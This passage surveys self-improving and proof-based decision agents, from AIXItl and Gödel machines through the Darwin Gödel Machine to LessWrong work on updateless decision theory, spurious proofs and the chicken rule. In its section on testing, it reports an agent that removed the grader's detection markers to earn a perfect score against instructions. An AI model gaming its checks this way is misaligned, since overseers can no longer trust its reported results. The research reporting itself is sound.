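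Hutter's optimality theorem compares AIXItl with any program that is within the limits on length and time and has a proof of validity within the proof limit. In every cycle, whatever the history, AIXItl follows a claim at least as high as that program's. This takes a setup time of order L² × 2^L and a running time of order 2^l × t per cycle. If the length limit l is 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters of text, there are more than 10^30 possible programs to run in each cycle. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. If the proof limit L is 1,000 bits, the number of strings to check before the first action has 302 digits.

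The theorem ranks programs by their claims rather than their performance. Hutter notes that a program might choose well but be unable to justify its choices with high claims, or might be valid but lack a short enough proof. He also notes that AIXItl can switch programs at any time, which may be like asking a chess player to finish a stranger's game.

Switching can even lose a reward that AIXItl had proved it could get. Suppose a program claims 6 because it can get 1 now and 5 later. In the next cycle it may claim only 1, which is still valid because a claim is only a lower bound. If another program then claims 2, AIXItl switches to it and may get only 3 in total.

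AIXItl is also separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. In the opening case, the world program contains the agent's own code. Beginning in 2011, work on such agents used proofs of lower bounds.

### The Gödel machine: proving only which is better

AIXItl can't change its own proof search, so it can never reduce the computation that search requires. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a machine that can rewrite all of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any existing learning method, and runs a proof searcher alongside it. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards, the resources that computation uses, and whatever its designers know about the environment.

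The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that, at some specified time,

u(switch to the new program) > u(keep the present software)

where u is expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. If the searcher finds such a proof in time, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite any of its software.

Keeping the present software includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. If adopting a small improvement now would prevent a much larger one that the searcher is about to find, the inequality is false, and a machine with sound axioms does not switch. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which states that any switch the machine makes is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

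The machine has to prove which side is higher, but it does not have to calculate either one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the brief time it takes, even if nobody can calculate the value of the rest of the machine's life. He also imagines a Gödel machine that uses AIXItl as its first problem solver, in an environment that gives a reward for each lever press. AIXItl would spend an extremely long time on its setup before pressing the lever. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that interrupting the setup to press the lever is better.

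A comparison can also be harder to prove than a lower bound. AIXItl can act on a proof that one option is worth at least 6. The Gödel machine must also prove that continuing as before is worth less, which requires a proof about everything its present software might do. A variant of the design replaces > with ≥, so the machine switches when it has proved that switching will not make things worse.

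The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation could settle the comparison, because a system strong enough to carry out that calculation would contradict itself if it also proved the wrong answer. Otherwise, the axioms must be sound. The machine's assumptions about the hardware and the environment must also be correct.

The machine may never find the proof. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true comparisons may be unprovable from the machine's axioms, and Schmidhuber says that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any switch worthwhile. Other proofs may exist but take too long to find. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to probabilities assigned by its designer, so a program with a probability of one in a million takes roughly a million times longer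 to succeed than it would alone.

The machine has particular trouble with proofs about its own later proofs. If it considers switching to a faster proof searcher that uses the same axioms, Löb's theorem prevents it from justifying the switch by proving that whatever those axioms prove is true, so it needs some other argument. Schmidhuber notes that the proof for a switch also covers all the later rewrites that the switch leads to. Having to cover them all makes that proof harder to find.

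Schmidhuber is less worried by Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide every interesting question about what programs compute. The theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life faces only a limited number of events.

If the search finds no proof, the machine keeps using its original problem solver, which has less time to run because the search takes some of it. The optimality theorem therefore does not guarantee any improvement. Schmidhuber replies that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often adopt changes without proof that they are useful, because the changes worked when they tried them.

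### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a new tool might help a program that writes code, or it might confuse the language model the program depends on. Their system instead makes the change and measures the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks.

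The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The system uses the selected agent's records of failed tasks to propose one improvement, which the agent then makes by editing its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The language model and the rules for selecting agents and maintaining the archive never change.

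One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 tasks Zhang and colleagues gave it, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0% of the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars.

The other benchmark was Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Since the original agent did about equally well on both sets, the best agent's lower score on the full benchmark suggests that some of the apparent gain came from selecting the agent that did best on those 50 tasks.

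Keeping agents that scored worse helped. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified had ancestors that did worse than their parents. A version of the system that always modified its best agent reached only 39.7%, and one that kept only its latest working agent reached 23.0%. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improvements to the agents could not improve later changes, the score was 39.0%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full method three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, but they report no repeat runs on SWE-bench Verified.

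The improvements sometimes carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. With the same model, the improvements found on Polyglot raised the score there only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable, but later findings cast doubt on how well it measures coding ability. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) and *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) report the results. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that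 leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

These faults don't explain the whole rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, because both agents used the same language model and faced the same kind of tests. But the faults make it harder to tell how much better the improved agent would be at other work. Zhang and colleagues also included the benchmark's hidden tests in the prompt that asked for improvements. They inspected the changes by hand and found no sign that any agent had built in the answers.

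They ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, restricted changes to the agents' own code, and recorded every change. They found no harmful behaviour, but one agent cheated in a separate experiment that rewarded agents for no longer making up the results of tools they had not used. The scoring program detected made-up results by looking for special markers in the agent's output. The agent got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the code that produced the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. Another agent did reduce the made-up results and scored 1.67 out of 2.

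Later systems have changed other parts of the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### What a test can guarantee

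A change can also pass a fair test by luck. Suppose a system tries 80 changes, none of which helps, and its test wrongly approves 5% of useless changes. If the test results are independent, the system has about a 98% chance of approving at least one.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this risk over the whole series of changes. Their system uses one set of results to find promising changes and another to test them. It also divides a fixed allowance for error among the tests. With a total allowance of 5%, for example, it could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first test, 1.25% in the second, and halve the figure for each later test. The chance that it ever accepts a change that is not an improvement then stays below 5%, however many changes it tries, provided that each test is valid given what happened before it. But the tenth test allows only about a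 0.005% chance of error, so a real improvement needs very strong evidence to pass. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between mistakes, missed improvements and the resources needed for testing.

Researchers are still looking for guarantees of this kind. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues alongside work on testing many hypotheses in sequence. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines whether agents can still generalise to new cases after modifying themselves, and considers the whole range of agents their changes could produce.

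Even with these guarantees, a test supports conclusions only about tasks like the ones in it. A proof covers every case that its axioms describe, including cases that would be impractical to test. Schmidhuber points out that testing one way of behaving over a machine's whole lifetime would use up that lifetime. However, a test does not require a correct formal description of the system and its environment, and it can reveal effects that such a description would have left out.

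Neither protects against a poor measure of success. The agent that removed the markers did what its score rewarded, and a Gödel machine could do something similar after proving that it would increase its expected utility. In Schmidhuber's example, a task rewards repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible, and the machine may delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher, to do this.

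Testing also requires a chance to try again. The Darwin Gödel Machine can make a change, test it on 60 tasks and go back to an earlier version. The agent in the opening case returns a number only once. It can't return 1, see the resulting utility and then return 2, so it still needs a way to choose when its search for a proof fails.

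## 2009 to 2010: the proof-searching agent and the conjecture about bargaining

An agent that gets only one chance to choose can't learn by trying its options first. In 2009 and 2010, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009, looked for decision rules for such an agent when it is a program inside a larger program. Wei Dai's rule used probabilities for mathematical claims, but he didn't specify where they would come from. Vladimir Slepnev's agent relied only on proofs, so it had no basis for choosing when it found none. The conjecture about bargaining came up in the discussion of Slepnev's agent.

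### Probabilities for mathematical claims

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) considers a decision algorithm S that can read its own code and whose input X contains everything the agent remembers and observes. Dai asks what would follow if S returned the output Y rather than some other output. An immediate consequence is that any program that calls S with the input X will receive Y. Other consequences follow by logic. If a different program always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output, then the choice of Y also determines what that program returns. S can therefore take account of a copy or a predictor that it cannot causally influence.

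The agent may not know which program describes its world, so its designer gives it a list of candidates and a utility u for each way they might run. For each possible output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over these execution histories, E. It returns the output with the largest value of

Σ P_Y(E) × u(E)

The probabilities come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and later discussions called the mathematical intuition module. In the opening case, the module would supply the probability that the digit is even. But Dai did not describe how the module would work. The post treats logical uncertainty as an open problem, and its use of expected utility as a "temporary placeholder" until someone solves it.

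Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, shows how much depends on the module. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying. The encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that an agent following causal decision theory refuses at that point, although it would have favoured agreeing beforehand to pay.

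Dai's algorithm still counts the tails case after seeing heads. Paying costs 100 dollars in half the cases. If paying increases by r the probability that the predictor expects payment, the agent gains an average of 10,000r dollars in the other half. The agent should therefore pay if r is more than 1%. To estimate r, the module must work out how the predictor's code depends on S.

An agent that reasons in this way is updateless, meaning it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai's post did not yet use the word "updateless". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible rule for turning inputs into outputs, without looking at its input, and then applies the best rule to the input it receives.

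Dai had explained the module to one participant in the 2010 discussion, who had come to think the idea could not work. Proving that the agent chooses well would require many assumptions about how well-behaved the module is, and human mathematical intuition does not meet them.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes an agent that needs no such module. Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, credited Dai, Nesov and Yudkowsky with the ideas behind it. The setting is the same as in the opening case. In pseudocode, A works like this:

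```
A():
    best_action = none
    best_utility = minus infinity
    for each string s up to the proof limit:
        if s is a valid proof of "A() = a implies U() = u":
            if u > best_utility:
                best_action = a
                best_utility = u
    return best_action
```

The proof limit leaves only finitely many strings to check, so the search always ends. A only looks for proofs about what U returns and never runs U, so the two can't call each other forever, as one participant had worried they would.

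In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. The world program is

```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    if A() = 2:  box2 = 0
    otherwise:   box2 = 1000000
    if A() = 2:  return box1 + box2
    otherwise:   return box2
```

The first "if" represents the predictor filling the opaque box, and the second represents the agent choosing. Short proofs show that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000. These proofs don't require looking at A's code, because U's code shows what happens in each case. A finds both proofs, returns 1 and gets the million.

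For this U, a simpler method would also work. One participant suggested that A could replace every call to itself in U with 1, run the modified program, do the same with 2, and compare the results. Proofs help when U's dependence on A is harder to see, such as when U contains a predictor whose code looks quite different from A's but always returns the same answer. A proof search can discover this dependence, which substituting values for the visible calls to A would miss.

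The method is meant only for worlds that depend on what A returns. If U examines A's code or measures how long A takes, no agent can do well in every world, because U could single out any agent and penalise it.

### Why the chosen theorem comes true

A returns 1, so "A() = 2" is false, and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000" is true whatever U contains. Most of what A proves about its options is trivially true in this way. But when A acts on a theorem, it returns the action named in the first half, which makes that half true. If the formal system F is sound, the second half is also true, so U returns the utility stated in the theorem.

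"A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000,000,000" is also trivially true when A returns 1, but A doesn't prove it, so it doesn't take both boxes. A participant explained why step by step. Suppose A could prove two different utilities for the action it does not take. Together, they would show that taking this action implies a contradiction, from which any utility follows. A would then also prove some higher utility, as long as the proof limit leaves room for the extra steps, and would take the action after all. A also cannot prove two utilities for the action it does take, because a step-by-step calculation in F proves which action that is, so F would contradict itself. If F is consistent, each action therefore has only one provable utility, and A returns 1.

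Another participant asked why A can't use this argument to prove that it will not return 2. With that proof, A could derive an enormous utility for returning 2, and the method would fail. But the argument assumes that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency. A therefore can't predict its own choice this way and can go on comparing its options.

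One participant lost this protection by trying to write the whole problem as axioms. With the actions numbered as above, the axioms were that A returns 1 or 2, that these actions bring utilities of 1,000,000 and 1,000, and that A never returns an action if the conditionals give a higher utility for the other. It follows that A returns 1. But then "A returns 2" is false, so "if A returns 2, the utility is 1,000,000,000" is true. By the third axiom, A therefore does not return 1, which is a contradiction. Another participant explained that the rule for turning proofs into actions must stay outside the theory in which the agent looks for those proofs.

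Slepnev saw the result as a workable notion of what a deterministic agent "could" do. A works out a consequence of returning 2 even though its code makes returning 2 impossible, and it never encounters the contradiction. He claimed this only for an agent's reasoning about itself and expected the method to fail badly if one agent used it to reason about another.

The method also depends on finding proofs. When a participant asked what A would do if it found none, Slepnev tentatively suggested that it might return a random action or zero. In the opening case, a random choice has an expected utility of 4.75 if the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, compared with 5 for returning 1. The loss is small only because the two actions have similar expected utilities.

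### True statements that mislead

One could combine the two approaches by giving Slepnev's agent a function that assigns probabilities to statements such as "A() = 1 implies U() = 10". The agent would multiply these probabilities by the utilities, add them up for each action and take the action with the highest total. A participant who discussed this idea had once thought that one could judge such a function by how much probability it gives to false statements. The participant then produced a counterexample, in which the world program is

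```
U():
    if A() = 1:  return 1000
    otherwise:   return 5
```

Suppose the function assigns 99% to "A() = 1 implies U() = 1" and 99% to "A() = 2 implies U() = 5". Action 1 then seems to be worth about 1 and action 2 about 5, so the agent returns 2 and gets 5 instead of 1,000. Yet both statements are true, the first because A did not return 1 and the second because it describes what happened.

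The function therefore passes the test even though it leads the agent to a bad choice, and it passes only because the agent acts on its estimates. If the agent had returned 1, U would have returned 1,000, and the function would have given 99% to a false statement. Judging the function by its record doesn't help either, because an agent that always acts on such estimates never creates a case in which they turn out to be wrong.

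Proof search handles this example correctly. A finds a short proof from U's code that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000, so it returns 1. F could also prove the misleading statement only if it could prove that A does not return 1. One participant concluded that "the truth vs provability distinction is actually the heart of decision theory".

Dai's module faces the same difficulty. It must supply a distribution P_Y for every output Y, including those the agent will not return, and nothing the agent later observes can show that the distributions for unreturned outputs were wrong. Replacing "A() = 1 implies U() = 1" with the probability that U returns 1 given that A returns 1 is not enough either. If the probability function assigns a probability close to 1 to A returning 2, it can assign nearly any probability to U returning 1 given that A returns 1 without being noticeably inaccurate overall.

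The participant who gave the example pointed out that proofs don't fully solve the problem of what would have happened otherwise. If A proves that action 1 brings 5 and action 2 brings 1,000, then A will get 1,000, but it doesn't follow that returning 1 would have brought 5. The participant doubted that this could lead A to a bad choice unless the proofs it needed were too long. Later work found that it can, through spurious proofs, which are valid only because the agent does not take the action in question.

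### Playing games against itself

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies of A, the world program calls A twice. A can easily prove that both calls return the same move, so it proves a utility of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and it cooperates. Slepnev did not think this would extend to games in general. He wrote that if the payoffs are changed so that the players' positions are no longer symmetrical, the agents are "back to square one".

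A participant tried to repair this with an argument based on Löb's theorem, which can let programs cooperate using proofs about each other. Suppose there is a short proof that the two agents make the same move. Each agent can then prove that mutual cooperation is the better of the two remaining results, so each will cooperate. The participant planned to turn this argument into a proof, inside F, that both cooperate.

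Slepnev objected to the step from "the agent proves that cooperation is better" to "the agent cooperates". Suppose the second agent has proved that cooperating brings 5 and defecting brings 2. If F is consistent, it will cooperate. But it searches every proof up to its limit, and if F were inconsistent, it might also find a proof that defecting brings 42. Proving inside F that the second agent cooperates requires ruling this out, and the obvious way to do that requires a proof that F is consistent. The participant accepted that the argument failed.

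Two other suggestions were to stop searching early and to give the agent a default. An agent might take an action as soon as it proved that the action was at least as good as the alternative. Or it might play the strategy with the best worst case unless it could prove that another would bring more. The participant who suggested the default thought it gave sensible results in several standard games with two choices per player, but later found a weakness. If each agent leaves its default only when it has such a proof, the two may never reach a result in which just one of them departs from its default, even if both would prefer that result.

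With more than two choices, someone also has to decide which outcome the default should favour. Slepnev saw this as a separate problem from getting programs to trust each other. A technique that makes agreements reliable can enforce a 7 and 3 split of the 10 dollars just as well as a 5 and 5 split. He called fairness and enforcement "orthogonal issues", and complained that people kept hoping a new method of enforcement would also produce a fair division.

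This led to his main argument, that anyone who wrote a utility-maximising program good enough to cooperate with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to play every other game well could use it to find a canonical "fair" outcome for every game, including every bargaining problem. They would only have to let it play each game against itself and record the result. Judging from the literature, Slepnev thought such a solution very unlikely to exist, so he thought the program very unlikely too. He made an exception for games in which the players can transfer utility to one another, which the Shapley value already covers by giving each player their average contribution to the groups they might join.

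The argument also needs the premise that a good program must do well against other good programs, not only against itself. Any program that always reaches agreement with itself provides some rule for dividing gains, but these rules could differ. Take the two people from the background section, one of whom values money by its square root. A program that follows the Nash product demands 6.67 dollars for the first person, and a program that always divides the dollars equally demands 5 for the second. Each does well against itself, but together they demand 11.67 dollars when only 10 are available, so they get nothing. With the added premise, good programs need compatible rules, which makes the argument for a single canonical solution much stronger.

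Even a program with a sensible rule can do badly against a simple opponent. Two programs read each other's code, and each demands a number of dollars. Each gets what it demands unless the total exceeds 10, in which case both get nothing. A maximiser might demand 5 against itself, but against the program "return 9" it does best by demanding 1. Either player would therefore gain by submitting "return 9" instead of a maximiser, so the pair of maximisers is not an equilibrium. A participant replied that the right response depends on why someone wrote "return 9". If they wrote it because they expected the maximiser to give in, a policy of refusing might have deterred them. If they paid no attention to the maximiser, refusing only loses a dollar. The participant could not formalise this reply.

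The literature was also a little more encouraging than Slepnev's argument implied. Later in the thread a participant, apparently Slepnev himself, reported that Nash's 1953 paper seemed to give a unique fair solution for every two-person game of this kind. The difficulty was to turn Nash's procedure into something that a utility maximiser would do for its own reasons. Another participant proposed treating the two players together as a single agent whose utility is

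log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂)

where each term is the logarithm of one player's gain from cooperating. The sum is the logarithm of the Nash product, so whatever maximises one maximises the other. This makes bargaining a problem of individual choice, but only once both players have agreed to act for the pair, and to measure its success in this way rather than another. With more than two players, there is still less agreement. Rasmusen wrote in 2020 that no model of such bargaining as a game between self-interested players had become standard.

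### The conjecture and its possible meanings

A participant answered Slepnev's main argument with a single sentence, predicting that "bargaining will be resolved simultaneously with the problem of deciding under uncertainty". The participant was referring to cases where the agent can't hope to prove that its utility is exactly some number, and gave no argument for the prediction.

Slepnev found the idea reasonable on its face, but objected that people had already tried to solve bargaining by making games "fuzzy" and that this was not enough. He also suspected that some games have no determinate solution because they leave out facts that decide the outcome in practice. He mentioned Rubinstein's model, in which the division depends on how quickly each player discounts the future. Someone who forgot to include the discount rates would find the game indeterminate.

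The objection about fuzzy games is correct about Nash's smoothing, which selects one division only with suitable assumptions about the uncertainty. But it does not fully address the conjecture, which concerns agents that have not finished their own reasoning, as Nash's players have. The objection could still be adapted. If the amount to be divided depended on a distant digit of pi, and both agents had probabilities for that digit, they would be in much the same position as Nash's players, and the result would again depend on those probabilities.

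The conjecture most naturally means that one device would work for both problems. Assigning probabilities to logical claims is an obvious candidate. In the failed argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither agent could prove what the other would do because neither could prove that F was consistent. An agent that was 99% sure of F's consistency could be almost as sure that the other would cooperate, and could act on that. It could also use the same device to assign a probability to the digit of pi in the opening case.

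Dividing 10 dollars is harder. As in Nash's demand game, predictions of 7 and 3 would come true if both agents held them, but so would predictions of 5 and 5. As in the example with 1,000 and 5, the predictions are accurate because the agents act on them, so accuracy alone can't determine which ones the agents should have. The device would also need a rule for choosing among self-fulfilling predictions, and that rule would be a solution to the bargaining problem.

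The conjecture could also mean that solving one problem would solve the other. Slepnev's argument supports this in one direction, since a program that could decide well in every situation, including games against itself, would provide a way to divide gains. The claim that a solution to bargaining would also solve decision-making is less convincing. In the opening case, one might treat "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" as two parties bargaining over what A should do. Action 1 gives them 10 and 0, and action 2 gives them 3 and 6. If A could randomise and disagreement gave both parties 0, the Nash product would be largest when A returned 1 with probability 2/7. At even odds on the digit, this has an expected utility of about 4.64, less than the 5 that A expects from always returning 1. The calculation also needs a disagreement point, and nothing in the case suggests one.

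Or perhaps both problems require information that their usual descriptions omit, as Slepnev's remark about discount rates suggests. Another participant made the related argument that payoffs are part of the world program, and changing them can change what an agent can infer from the program's code, so one should not expect a simple formula that depends only on the payoffs. This fits bargaining well, because a table of payoffs does not determine how to divide the 10 dollars. The opening case is different, because the code of U already determines the digit, and A lacks only the time to calculate it or a good way to estimate it.

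Agents in both situations plausibly need to estimate things they can't prove, and the discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a specific reason to think so. But nothing in the thread shows that a good method for making such estimates would also select one division of the gains.

### Weighting unproved assumptions

The same thread contains an attempt to estimate utilities when the search finds no exact-utility proof. A participant proposed that A look for proofs of statements of the form

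(X and A() = a) implies U() = u

where X is an assumption that A has not proved. Some statements of this form are always easy to prove. For each action, A would collect the assumptions and utilities it found, give each utility a weight equal to 1 divided by the length of X, and add up the results. Short assumptions would therefore count for more than long ones.

Suppose that in the opening case A considers only "the digit is even", which takes 20 symbols to write in its formal language, and "the digit is not even", which takes 21. The weights are 1/20 and 1/21. After dividing by the total weight, action 1 is worth about 5.12 and action 2 about 4.46, so A returns 1. These values are close to the 5 and 4.5 that A gets by treating even and odd as equally likely. The small differences come entirely from the notation, and they would be reversed in a language with a basic symbol for "odd" and none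 for "even".

A much worse problem is that X can be false, as Slepnev immediately pointed out. "0 = 1" takes only three symbols, so it gets a large weight, and any utility follows from it. A can prove that if 0 = 1 and A() = 1, then U() is a million, or any larger number it has room to write, and it can prove the same for action 2. The estimates become arbitrarily large and unrelated to U. The participant who made the proposal conceded this but still felt there must be a way around it.

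Forbidding obvious falsehoods would not be enough. "A() = 2" is a reasonable assumption, but it contradicts "A() = 1", so any utility again follows from the two together. The assumptions about the digit can cause the same problem. One of them is false, and with a high enough proof limit, A could refute it and then derive any utility from it. A would therefore choose sensibly while its search was short, but its proofs could stop guiding its choice once it was able to calculate the digit.

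One participant mentioned relevant and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Such a logic would block these derivations, but it would not explain why the length of an assumption should measure its probability. Another participant objected that A gives no weight to assumptions it has not examined. Its estimates could be arbitrarily far from those of an ideal Bayesian agent, because even a very improbable assumption can matter if enough utility depends on it.

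Another suggestion was to take the assumptions from the world program instead of letting A invent them. Suppose U calls a subprogram, fact(), that returns 1 if some claim is true and 0 if it is false. A would prove the utility of each action in both cases, then weight the utilities by the probabilities of the cases. In the opening case, fact() would calculate the parity of the digit. This prevents A from simply assuming that 0 = 1, but one of the two cases is still false, and a longer search could exploit it. A also needs a probability that fact() returns 1. The participant suggested that A might use a prior distribution or "magically infer" one, so the agent would again need something like Dai's module.

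## 2011 to 2015: why proofs of exact utility are hard to find and to trust

Slepnev's 2010 agent acts only on what it can prove, which protects it from confident but baseless estimates. Over the next few years, Slepnev, Nesov and others found that a valid proof can mislead an agent just as badly. They worked out how to prevent this in simple worlds. But their agents still need a proof of exact utility for every action, and in some worlds there isn't one.

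### The 5-or-10 problem

Let action 1 pay 5 and action 2 pay 10:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:  return 5
    otherwise:   return 10
```

A should return 2, and a few lines of reasoning from U's code prove both utilities. The 2010 agent returns 2 if its proof limit is high enough, because it examines every proof up to the limit and takes the action with the highest utility it finds. But someone has to choose that limit, and nothing in U's code determines how high it should be.

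A can do without a limit by searching until it has one proof for each action, then taking the action with the higher proven utility. Suppose A would receive 10 if it returned 2, but it first finds proofs of "A() = 1 implies U() = 5" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 0". It compares 5 with 0 and returns 1. This makes "A() = 2" false, so "A() = 2 implies U() = 0" is true, and its proof contains no mistake. A proof that is valid only because A does not take the action it describes is called spurious.

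*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the order of the search can make this outcome certain (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. Since a program can search for a proof and stop when it finds one, the agent can also use the oracle to check whether a proof exists. For each action, the agent checks possible utilities one at a time and settles on the first that can be proved in Peano arithmetic. Suppose it checks 5 first for action 1 and 0 first for action 2.

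If Peano arithmetic proves that A returns 1, it also proves that A does not return 2. By the principle of explosion, it then proves "A() = 2 implies U() = 0". The agent asks about 0 before 10, so it settles on 0 for action 2. It settles on 5 for action 1, and therefore returns 1. Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument about the agent's code, so it proves

Prov(⌜A() = 1⌝) → A() = 1

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves that A returns 1. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, A does return 1 and gets 5. The argument would fail if the agent asked about 10 first for action 2. The agent is trapped because it asks its questions in a harmless-looking order and Peano arithmetic can prove facts about that order.

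### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy, found by April 2011, was to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If A finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. People in these discussions called this "playing chicken with the universe", and the instruction became known as the chicken rule.

Slepnev combined the rule with a halting oracle in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, posted in December 2011. The agent uses a formal system F, such as Peano arithmetic, and works like this:

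```
A():
    for each action a:
        if F proves "A() ≠ a":  return a
    for each action a:
        find a u such that F proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
        if there is no such u:  give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

Slepnev proved with two lemmas that this agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The same lemmas settle the 5-or-10 problem.

By Lemma 1, F proves that action 1 yields a utility of 5 and that action 2 yields a utility of 10. Both proofs use only U's code and assume nothing about A except that it returns some action.

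Lemma 2 is that F proves no other utility for either action. Suppose F proved that action 2 gives utility 0 as well as 10. U can't return both, so F would prove that A does not return 2. The chicken rule would then make A return an action that F had proved A would not return. F would have proved something false, which a sound system never does.

A therefore finds 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and returns 2. A never applies the chicken rule if F is sound, but having the rule keeps the spurious proofs from existing.

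Slepnev's post originally said that a violation of Lemma 2 would make F inconsistent, but he changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. Suppose F proves that A will not take the first action on its list. A then takes that action, and F can verify this from its own proof and A's code, so F contradicts itself. This argument fails for the next action on the list, where a consistent system can still mislead the agent.

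Suppose A uses the consistent but unsound system from the background section, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", and checks action 2 before action 1. The system proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that it proves every statement, including "A() ≠ 2". From this it proves that the chicken rule makes A return 2, and so that "A() ≠ 1". Since the system is consistent and proves that A returns 2, it does not also prove "A() ≠ 2". A therefore passes the check for action 2, finds the proof of "A() ≠ 1", and returns 1. It gets 5, and it would have returned 1 whatever the utilities of the two actions. A derivation in the comments on Slepnev's post gives the general form of this argument.

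The oracle also matters, because F can't simulate an agent that consults one. If A were an ordinary program that stops, F could simulate it step by step and prove which action it returns. Any claim about the utility of the other action would then have a proof, and A could only try to decide before it found one. With the oracle, one can still prove that A returns 2, but only in a stronger theory that proves F is sound, such as the standard axioms of set theory.

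### Other ways to keep every option open

The chicken rule looks perverse, and readers of Slepnev's post suggested gentler rules. One was to ignore any action that A has proved it will not take and choose the best of the rest. Another participant objected that F would then determine the decision. If F proved that A returns 1, the agent would drop action 2 and return 1, and a comparison of 5 with 10 would never have influenced its choice.

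Another idea was to suppose that every agent has a tiny probability of acting at random. "A() = 2" would then always be possible, and A could estimate how likely each utility is given that action. This is harder when a world contains several copies of A. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies, if only one acts at random, its move gives no information about the other's. For the method to work as intended, the copies would have to make the same random move at the same time, which Slepnev thought unrealistic.

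Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to think that agents of this kind can't avoid something like the chicken rule. The agent in that paper has no separate chicken rule, only an order in which it asks about utilities. If F refutes an action, F proves every utility for it, so the agent assigns the action whichever utility it asks about first. If that utility is at least as high as any the world could yield, the refuted action looks at least as good as any other and the agent takes it, which is impossible if F is sound. Asking about the best utilities first therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that, in this model, no other order guarantees the best result whatever utilities the actions yield.

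The theorem covers only agents that know everything Peano arithmetic proves and can predict their own search order. Benson-Tilsen is also uneasy about the rule because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. An agent that used probabilities could take any action it assigned probability 0, but in one framework for such probabilities, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

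### Doing without the oracle

Nobody can build a halting oracle, but a real agent can still use the chicken rule if it searches, up to a high enough limit, for proofs that it won't take a given action.

Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, explained how far A must check for refutations when the length of the proofs it needs is known. Suppose that the proofs that action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10 are each at most L symbols long, and that A examines proofs in order of length. A will then decide before it reaches any proof longer than L, so only a spurious proof of at most L symbols can mislead it. Joining a spurious proof that action 2 pays 0 to the intended proof that it pays 10 gives a proof that A does not return 2, and this refutation is at most slightly longer than 2L. If A first checks for refutations up to that length, the chicken rule covers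 every spurious proof that could mislead it.

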